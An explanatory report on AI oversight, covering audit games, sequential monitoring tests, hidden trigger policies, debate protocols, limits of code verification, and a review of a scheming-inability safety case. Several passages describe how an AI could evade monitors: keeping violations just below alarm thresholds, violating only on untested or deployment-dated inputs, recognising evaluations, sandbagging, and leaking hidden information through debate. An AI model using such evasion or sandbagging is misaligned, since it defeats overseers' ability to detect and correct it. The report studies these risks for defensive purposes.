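An overseer that catches half of all violations in testing can expect at most 7.4 violations in use, and one that catches a tenth can expect at most 37. The overseer could estimate this detection rate, *d*, by planting violations and counting how many the reviewers find. But *d* has to be the rate for the kind of violation that is hardest to find, because the AI may commit that kind. For the undetectable option in Kovařík and colleagues' model, *d* is 0, so there is no limit below 10,000.

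Finally, suppose that a fraction Q of real uses are unlike anything in the tests. The AI could violate in every one of them and still pass, which adds up to QM violations however large N is. If Q is 1%, that is 100 violations on top of the 3.7. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would lower the total limit from about 104 to just over 100. The part of the limit that more tests can reduce falls to about 100 after only 37 tests. So if Q is 1%, an overseer with more than a few dozen tests would gain more from making them resemble real use than from running more of them.

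In the audit game, where a test costs 1 and a missed violation costs 10, the cheapest number of tests for 10,000 uses is about 192. The worst-case expected loss is then about 384, half from testing and half from missed violations. Committing to audit 21% of rounds would cost 2,100. But random audits still work when the AI recognises real use, because any real use may turn out to be audited. Once the AI can recognise more than about 1.7% of uses, announced audits have the smaller worst-case loss, provided the AI believes them and the overseer is right about its payoffs. (The audit game also leaves out the value of the AI's work, which the overseer loses if it rejects the AI.)

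### Watching the AI in use

An overseer can keep collecting evidence after deployment. The inputs then come from real use, so the overseer no longer has to make tests realistic, but violations may cause harm before the overseer responds.

The overseer can't repeat the 95% calculation after every round and stop when the result looks bad, because with enough attempts some stretch of rounds will look bad by chance. A *sequential test* corrects for this repeated checking. Suppose the overseer accepts a violation rate of 0.1%, perhaps because honest mistakes are unavoidable, and wants an alarm if the true rate is 0.2%. It starts a score at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.002/0.001 = 2 after each violation and by 0.998/0.999 after each clean round, so about 690 clean rounds cancel one violation. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 1/α. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance that the alarm *ever*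 sounds is at most α.

The average time to detection depends on how different the two policies are. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, use the standard result that for small α it is about

log(1/α) / KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which one observation raises the logarithm of the score when the AI follows the policy under suspicion. For a true rate q and an accepted rate p,

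KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

with natural logarithms throughout. For 0.2% and 0.1%, KL is about 0.000387. With α = 0.01, log(1/α) is about 4.6, so detection takes about 11,900 rounds on average. That is longer than the whole deployment of 10,000 uses.

Larger differences take far fewer rounds to detect. An AI that violates in 1% of rounds instead of 0.1% sets off the corresponding alarm after about 330 rounds, and telling a 20% violation rate from the audit game's 10% takes about 104 rounds. All of these numbers assume that the overseer checks every round. If it checks one in five at random, they are five times as large.

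An AI that knows the settings of the first alarm can stay below it. The score tends to rise only if the violation rate is above about 0.144%, so an AI that keeps to 0.14% will probably never set off the alarm. But this allows it only about 14 violations in 10,000 uses, instead of the accepted 10. Even if it timed its violations perfectly, it could commit at most 21 without setting off the alarm. The overseer can rely on that maximum without assuming anything about the AI, as long as the overseer sees every violation.

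Harris and colleagues study a harder case, in which a single output may not show whether anything is wrong. A monitor expects outputs from a reference policy, but an agent may have switched to a policy that earns the agent more reward. The agent collects this reward until the monitor detects the change. Its expected total is roughly log(1/α) times its average reward per round divided by the KL divergence, so its best policy is the one with the most reward per unit of KL divergence. At equilibrium, the monitor tests for exactly that policy.

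To do this, the monitor has to know the reference policy's probability for each output, the distribution of prompts, and what the agent is rewarded for, but not the agent's actual policy. In the experiments, every prompt was "Once upon a time", and the agent gained from longer responses, as a company that charges by the word might. The monitor trained its own copy of the model on the same reward and used that copy as the policy it suspected the agent of using.

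Harris and colleagues compared this with two other tests. One looked for the agent's actual policy, which no real monitor would have. The other averaged the evidence over several policies trained with different strengths of the same reward. The averaging test assumes less, because the monitor doesn't have to settle on one guess about how far the agent would go. The table gives the average number of responses before detection, followed by the false-alarm rate, which was supposed to stay below 5%. The margin is the amount by which the reference policy's average reward falls below zero.

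| Model and margin | Actual policy | Monitor's own copy | Average over several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.0 / 0% | 1.1 / 0% | 1.0 / 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.5 / 4% | 6.6 / 6% | 20.4 / 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.9 / 3% | 5.3 / 1% | 9.5 / 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.8 / 4% | 4.4 / 3% | 6.2 / 9% |

The averaging test was slower with the Llama model and raised false alarms in 9% to 20% of trials. I don't think this shows that assuming less has to cause more false alarms. In theory, an average of valid scores is also a valid score, so its false-alarm rate should also stay below 5%. With 100 samples, a true rate of 5% would hardly ever produce an observed rate of 20% by chance. Something in the implementation must have violated the theory's conditions, perhaps a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate the responses and those used to score them. An overseer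 applying any of these tests to a language model should first measure the false-alarm rate on outputs it knows to be honest.

The more serious limitation is that the monitor's test can miss an agent whose goal differs from the one the monitor assumed. Harris and colleagues show that the test eventually catches any policy that is, on average, closer in KL to the suspected policy than to the reference. In their equilibrium, this means any policy with a positive average of the assumed reward. The monitor therefore needn't guess how the agent lengthens its responses. But if the agent has another goal, such as inserting vulnerabilities into responses of normal length, the score may fall indefinitely and never trigger the alarm.

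An overseer can avoid guessing the other side's strategy if it can measure the harm directly. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, show this for companies that charge for each token, or word fragment, that a language model reads or writes. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so a dishonest company could report that its model wrote "Tangier, Morocco" in seven tokens when it used four, and the customer would see the same text.

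The auditor knows the model's next-token probabilities, so it can estimate how many tokens an honest report would contain on average for that text. It compares this estimate with the reported count and adds up the evidence in another sequential test. Within about 70 outputs, the test caught the dishonest policies that Artola Velasco and colleagues tried, while keeping false alarms below 5%. Under suitable conditions, the guarantee covers every policy that reports extra tokens for the same text, because adding tokens is the only way to profit from misreporting how a text was tokenized. An overseer looking for hidden vulnerabilities has no comparable quantity to measure.

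### Policies that no sample can tell apart

Some violations escape tests because they are rare, and more tests will eventually find them. Others occur only on inputs that the tests never include. Suppose one AI always complies, while another complies on every input except those dated after next January. Any test run this year gives the same result for both, so no number of these tests can change the overseer's relative odds on the two. (An overseer in a self-confirming equilibrium can keep false beliefs for a similar reason.) Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them later, because their programming delayed the change by several months.

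Clean tests can raise the probability an overseer assigns to a hidden policy, under which the AI violates only on inputs outside the tests. Suppose the overseer starts with a 50% belief that the AI always complies, 40% that it violates often, and 10% that it follows the hidden policy. A long clean record nearly rules out frequent violations, so the probability of full compliance rises to 83% and that of the hidden policy to 17%.

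Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly an evaluator can misjudge the risk in such cases. Suppose the AI's behaviour changes when some trigger is present, as it is in at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of real ones. Srivastava's own example is a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. If L is the extra harm per triggered use, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for any method of estimating the risk from *m* random tests there is some AI for which the average error is at least

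(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If the trigger never appears in tests, ε is 0 and the lower bound on the error doesn't depend on *m*. If the trigger appears in 1% of real uses and L = 1, the average error is then at least 0.25 percentage points, or 25 violations in 10,000 uses, however many tests the overseer runs. If the trigger instead appears in one test input in 10,000, the overseer needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These are worst-case results, and they don't show that real AIs have such triggers.

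An evaluator that chooses its own inputs can do better because it can search for conditions such as snow, but it can't feasibly search for a secret password. Srivastava shows, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that someone with secret information can activate a behaviour that no evaluator without it could find in a feasible amount of time. An AI that recognises tests doesn't need a password. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if an AI can infer from the test itself that it is being evaluated, its behaviour alone can't rule out a policy that changes in deployment.

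Better statistics help only with the problem that harmful outputs may be rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs. This could save an overseer many samples on the inputs it already has, but the estimate still wouldn't cover kinds of input the overseer had left out. To tell apart two policies that agree on every sampled input, the overseer needs a different kind of evidence. It might use a probe of the AI's internal state that indicates whether the trigger is active, though in Srivastava's analysis the evaluator also needs samples from real use and has to know how often the probe is wrong. Formal verification could in principle cover inputs that nobody has sampled, but it also has limits.

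## Which oversight guarantees survive without common knowledge?

The M/(eN) limit on harm after a clean test record holds whatever the AI wants or believes. Some other guarantees share this property, and others need only a little knowledge, such as a limit on what the AI could gain from a violation. It helps to start with the guarantees that need no knowledge of the AI and add requirements from there. (Calculations without a named source are this report's own.)

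### Auditing every round

In the audit game, an overseer that audits every round gets −1 a round, whatever the AI does. At any lower audit rate *a*, the overseer gets −10 + 9*a* if the AI always violates, which is worse than −1. The overseer's security level is therefore −1, and auditing every round is its maximin strategy.

The overseer's payoff at the Nash equilibrium is also −1. But if it audits at the equilibrium rate of 20% and the AI violates in every round, the overseer gets −8.2. The equilibrium strategy therefore risks a large loss, and its expected payoff at equilibrium is no higher than the payoff the safe strategy guarantees. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, discussed games with this feature and questioned why a player should choose the equilibrium strategy.

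The AI is in the same position, since it can guarantee its equilibrium payoff of 0 by complying. If both sides play safe, the overseer audits every round and the AI always complies. This isn't an equilibrium, but neither side needs to know anything about the other to play this way.

The guarantee assumes that audits catch every violation. If they miss 5%, the security level falls to −1.5. The guarantee also sacrifices a lot of payoff, since a believed commitment to audit 21% of rounds lowers it by only 0.21 a round.

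In a zero-sum game, where the AI gains exactly what the overseer loses, the overseer's equilibrium strategy is as safe as its maximin strategy. At an equilibrium, the AI can't gain by changing its strategy, so it can't hurt the overseer by changing it either. The overseer's equilibrium strategy therefore secures at least its equilibrium payoff, whatever the AI does. No other strategy can guarantee more, because the AI could keep to its own equilibrium strategy, against which the overseer is already doing as well as it can.

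This argument fails in the audit game because the AI's payoff doesn't match the overseer's loss. At a 20% audit rate, the AI gets 0 on average whether it complies or violates, while the overseer gets −0.2 if the AI complies and −8.2 if it violates. If we change the AI's payoffs so that it gains whatever the overseer loses, the equilibrium audit rate rises from 20% to 100%.

An overseer that doesn't know the AI's payoffs can treat the game as zero-sum and rely on the resulting strategy. The equilibrium then describes a worst case, and the overseer shouldn't read it as a forecast of what the AI will do.

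### Learning with little regret

An overseer can keep most of this protection without auditing constantly. Under exponential weights, a standard learning rule, it starts with a 50% chance of auditing. After each round, it calculates the loss it would have had from auditing and from not auditing, then shifts its odds towards the option with the smaller loss. With the usual learning rate for 10,000 rounds, each compliant round lowers the odds of an audit by about 0.2%, and each violation raises them by about 2.1%.

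With two actions, losses that range over L, and T rounds, the overseer's expected regret is at most

L × √(T ln 2 / 2)

For L = 10 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 589, or 0.06 a round. Since auditing every round loses 1 a round, the overseer loses at most about 1.06 a round on average, whatever the AI does. If the AI always complies, the overseer loses at most 0.06 a round. These limits hold as long as the AI can't predict the individual random choices, and the rule needs no information about the AI's payoffs, rationality or beliefs.

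However, a regret bound limits only the total loss. If the AI complies for 9,000 rounds and then violates 1,000 times in a row, the overseer has almost stopped auditing by the time the violations start, and it misses about 967 of them. Its average loss is still about 1 per round, as guaranteed.

The rule also assumes that the overseer eventually learns what happened in every round, as did the alarm that triggered constant auditing after 18 violations. If only audits reveal violations, an overseer that counts unaudited rounds as clean loses its guarantee. An AI that complied for the first 1,500 rounds would bring the audit rate below 3%. It could then violate in every remaining round while the rate kept falling, and the overseer would lose about 8.5 a round.

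The remedy is again to audit at random and give each result more weight when audits are rare. If the overseer keeps its audit rate at or above about 0.8%, it can limit its expected shortfall to about 0.16 per round, compared with 0.06 when it sees everything.

Regret's other weakness is that it holds the AI's moves fixed, and random audits don't help with that. At the Nash equilibrium, the AI violates in 10% of rounds. Against that record, the overseer gets −1 whether it always audits or never does, so it has no regret. But it would have gotten −0.21 if it had made a commitment that the AI believed.

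Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a stricter measure called policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to different choices. They proved that no learning rule can keep it low against every opponent that remembers the whole history. For example, one AI might comply forever if the overseer audits the first round and violate forever if it doesn't, while another does the reverse. The overseer can't tell which AI it faces until it has made that choice. If the AI reacts only to the last few rounds, the overseer can keep policy regret low by repeating each choice long enough to see the reaction.

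An overseer that knows more can use a better benchmark. Das and colleagues let the agency in their benefits model learn when it doesn't know how many applicants of each type will apply, and when the mix changes every round. With T rounds, *n* applicants and *m* types, its regret grows no faster than

n√(T m² log m)

Applicants in this model choose a new response to each audit policy, so the benchmark accounts for their reactions. But the model still assumes that penalties are known and audit rates are visible.

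### Rules that work whatever the AI believes

Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants. The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would advance by relying on less and less common knowledge, a view now called the Wilson doctrine. A familiar mechanism is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is a *dominant* strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other bid whatever the other bidders do.

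In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris asked which rules work whatever players believe about each other, including about each other's beliefs. They found that, in a broad class of settings, such rules must give each player a reason to follow them even after learning everything the others know. If each player's payoff depends only on the outcome and its own private information, following the rules honestly must be a dominant strategy.

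No system of rewards and penalties can make compliance dominant in the audit game. The overseer can reward or punish only what it sees, and in an unaudited round it sees the same thing whether the AI complied or violated. The AI therefore always gains 2 by violating in that round. To make compliance dominant, the overseer would have to remove that gain, perhaps by blocking the forbidden shortcut, or ensure that every violation leaves a trace that someone later checks.

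If it can do neither, it can commit to an audit rate. It then needs only a rough idea of the AI's payoffs. If an undetected violation gains the AI at most G, and a detected one costs it at least C, an audit rate just above

G / (G + C)

deters every AI within those limits. If the overseer knows only that the gain is at most 4 and the cost at least 6, it has to audit a little over 40% of rounds. That is about twice what exact knowledge of the payoffs would allow, but still much cheaper than auditing every round. The AI must also believe the rate, and the overseer should add a margin if the AI has seen only a few audits. If the limits are wrong and the AI always violates, the overseer gets about −6.4.

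Holland and colleagues write that Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how a designer can encourage honesty and obedience without knowing the agents' preferences or capabilities.

A designer who can choose the AI's payoffs could go further. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies this idea to Garber and colleagues' off-switch game. (A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown.) The assistant's payoff has five parts, weighted so that earlier ones matter more: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing the task.

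For example, suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the task payoff ranges from −1 to 1. If the assistant waits, it gets at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, causes the worst side effects and fails at the task. If it acts without approval, it gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So waiting is better whatever the assistant believes about the human.

In the file-deletion example, the best plan without communication let the assistant bypass the human and had an average payoff of 7/4. Nayebi's assistant would always wait, but it can also send truthful messages. If it told the human which code it had, she could approve exactly the good combinations, and the average payoff would rise to 2. So deference need not lower performance when the two can communicate.

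The guarantee depends on the AI actually having these payoffs, which is a stronger requirement than any considered so far. Nayebi allows for some error in training, but the theorem limits the *largest* error over all possible situations, and an overseer can measure errors only in the situations it samples. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, which could be small even if the AI was badly wrong in a few cases. The limit on the failure probability also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If each round counts for 90% of the one before, that factor is about 340,000 after 100 rounds, so the result is informative only if the errors are tiny.

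Deference doesn't guarantee good results either. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and shutting down −1, but the human approves everything, so a perfectly deferential assistant still does harm.

### Debate with an honest opponent

In AI debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who couldn't answer it alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, analyzed what the debaters would do if both played optimally. Later versions borrow stronger guarantees from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover. Completeness means that an honest debater can convince the judge of a true claim whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that an honest opponent can defeat a false claim whatever the debater making it does.

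*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a protocol of this kind by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Debater A claims that a long computation, some of whose steps may depend on human judgement, will probably output 1. At each step, A states the probability that the next bit is 1, and debater B can accept or challenge it. If B challenges it, the judge checks only that step, by sampling it many times, and decides the debate on the result. If the claim is true, A has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time against any strategy B uses.

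The judge doesn't have to know what either debater wants. But soundness is useful only if B plays the honest strategy and can carry it out. The guarantee doesn't cover debaters that cooperate to deceive the judge. Holland and colleagues note that an honest debater may need far more computing power than a dishonest one that hides an error in a complicated argument. A newer protocol removes this disadvantage, but only under extra assumptions about the argument's stability.

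The equilibrium argument is stronger for debate than for the audit game. If the debaters care only about winning, debate is zero-sum, so a debater with a strategy that wins two-thirds of the time against any opponent also wins at least that often at any equilibrium. But the debater may use a different strategy at equilibrium.

Holland and colleagues study what a debater can do with this freedom. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe does so truthfully, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, a question nobody asked the judge to consider. In the formal version, the debater raises or lowers every probability it reports by a small amount Δ, depending on a hidden fact. The judge's checks have a tolerance set by a number *d*. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), the shifts change A's chance of winning by no more than about 1.3 percentage points. But the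 information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until most of it is revealed.

The leak may be slow, though. At the lowest sensitivity to error that the theorems cover, *d* is 150, so Δ has to be below 1/2,400. Ignoring constant factors, the transcript would need nearly 6 million steps to reveal most of the hidden fact. With the same *d*, the judge needs about 20 million samples to settle a single challenge, which rules out human judges unless the constants can be made much smaller.

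As a partial remedy, B can also challenge A when A's errors over a window of W steps lean consistently in one direction. This catches shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so a window of 257 steps is enough to catch some shifts that previously escaped challenge. Holland and colleagues say this rule limits only the strategy they studied. A debater that alternated the direction of its shifts in a prearranged pattern could keep its average error near zero.

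### Reading the code

Nayebi shows that no procedure can examine the complete code of any AI and correctly decide whether it will ever violate. Such a procedure would let an overseer prove that an AI will never violate without any theory of its motives. Suppose an AI runs some other program internally and violates only if that program finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether such an AI will ever violate could also tell whether any program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Using debate or another published oversight protocol doesn't remove this obstacle.

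Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides from the code alone whether a program may run, and must support each decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it opens the safe. But no set of checkable rules can certify all the safe programs without also certifying some unsafe ones.

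Suppose a program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens a vault if it finds one. Reliable rules can never certify this program, because it would then open the vault and be unsafe. It therefore searches forever and never opens the vault, so it is safe but uncertified. Pérez-Acle shows that any reliable set of rules fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rules themselves.

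The gatekeeper in this model knows the rules exactly, can read all the code, and has unlimited time. Common knowledge of the AI's payoffs wouldn't help it, because it lacks a method of calculation.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in a sealed environment for the whole period and watching what it does. Any gatekeeper that answers well before the time is up will be wrong about some program, because a program could compute the gatekeeper's decision about it and then do the opposite. Each run also covers only one input. A 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^80 possible forms, so an overseer can't run an AI on all of them.

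Nayebi also claims that a computer can efficiently check safety over a limited number of steps, where safety means that the AI has zero probability of a violation within those steps. But the procedure in the proof runs the AI repeatedly and classifies it as safe if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so it would approve an AI that violates in 10% of runs. Repeated runs can estimate how often an AI violates, within the limits of a finite sample, but they can't show that the rate is zero.

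These results concern the worst case, and ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a test of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. However, an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper won't write random programs.

The gatekeeper can avoid the problem by refusing some safe programs. It needs only a checkable list that includes everything it is obliged to admit and nothing it has to refuse. Operating systems already do this with eBPF, which lets users add small programs to the system's core only if an automatic checker can prove them safe. Designers can also require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else, because a finite record can confirm that the program did it.

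### Showing that the AI is unable to do harm

An overseer can also argue that the AI couldn't do serious harm even if it wanted to. In the audit game, such a limit on harm would lower the overseer's loss from a missed violation. If the AI could do at most 0.5 of damage, an overseer that never audited would lose at most 0.5 a round, whatever it believed about the AI's motives. That is less than the 1 a round it loses by always auditing.

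The overseer needs strong evidence to justify not auditing. If the true damage might be 10, not auditing is better in the worst case only if the overseer puts the chance of that much damage below about 5%. If the true damage might be 10,000, the chance has to be below about 0.005%.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind, called a safety case, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, Google DeepMind claimed that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that the model lacked at least one of these.

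*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked scheming abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it would lack them in deployment. The safety case also didn't define severe harm or explain who would use the model and which tools it would have.

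The reviewers also doubted that an AI would need exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required concealment. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight's loss falls below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm that Barrett and colleagues adopted. Both incidents show that ordinary checks can let through a single change that does enormous harm. But they were accidents, so they don't show that a person or an AI could cause such damage on purpose without attracting attention.

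The most important gap for common knowledge is that DeepMind offered no proof that the model wasn't *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on the tests. Inability arguments are attractive because they don't depend on the AI's motives. But if the AI can choose to fail, its score depends on its motives and its beliefs about the tests, so the overseer still needs to know its motives.

An inability argument also fails once a model gains the abilities that the safety case assumes it lacks. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are actively trying to give their models some of these abilities, because they make the models more useful.

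### The guarantees compared

In this table, "holds" means the guarantee doesn't require common knowledge of payoffs or strategies, provided its other assumptions are true. Numerical costs are for the audit game unless otherwise noted.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | Without common knowledge | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play, with 20% audits and 10% violations | Each side knows the payoffs and correctly predicts the other | Fails | Up to 8.2 a round if the AI always violates |
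| Security level from auditing every round | Audits stop violations | Holds | 1 a round |
| Equilibrium of a zero-sum game | The overseer knows its own losses | Holds as a worst case, though not as a prediction | 1 a round in the zero-sum audit game |
| Low regret | The overseer learns about every violation | Holds on average, weakens if only audits reveal violations, and can mislead if the AI reacts | At most 0.06 a round more than the best fixed action, or 0.16 if only audits reveal violations |
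| Announced audit rate | Limits on the AI's payoffs, and an AI that believes the rate and best-responds | Weakens | 0.21 a round if the payoffs are known, about 0.4 if they are known only roughly |
| Dominant compliance | No gain from an undetected violation, or a later check that finds every one | Holds whatever the AI believes | Blocking the gain or checking every trace |
| Nayebi's deference | The AI really has the designed payoffs | Holds for one round, weakens quickly over many | Waiting for approval, and a human who refuses harmful actions |
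| Limit on harm after clean tests | Tests resemble real use and reveal violations | Holds for inputs like those in the tests | Enough tests, and rejecting any AI that fails |
| Correct verdict in debate | One capable debater plays the honest strategy | Holds for the verdict, but not for what else the transcript reveals | About 20 million samples per challenge in the version above |
| Proof that an AI will never violate | Complete code | Fails for AIs in general, even with common knowledge | Refusing some safe programs makes it possible for the rest |
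| Check over a limited time | Complete code and a fixed time limit | Holds for each input checked | Up to the full running time for each input |
| Inability to do harm | A reliable limit on the AI's abilities | Weakens if the AI may be sandbagging | Realistic tests, repeated as the AI's abilities grow |
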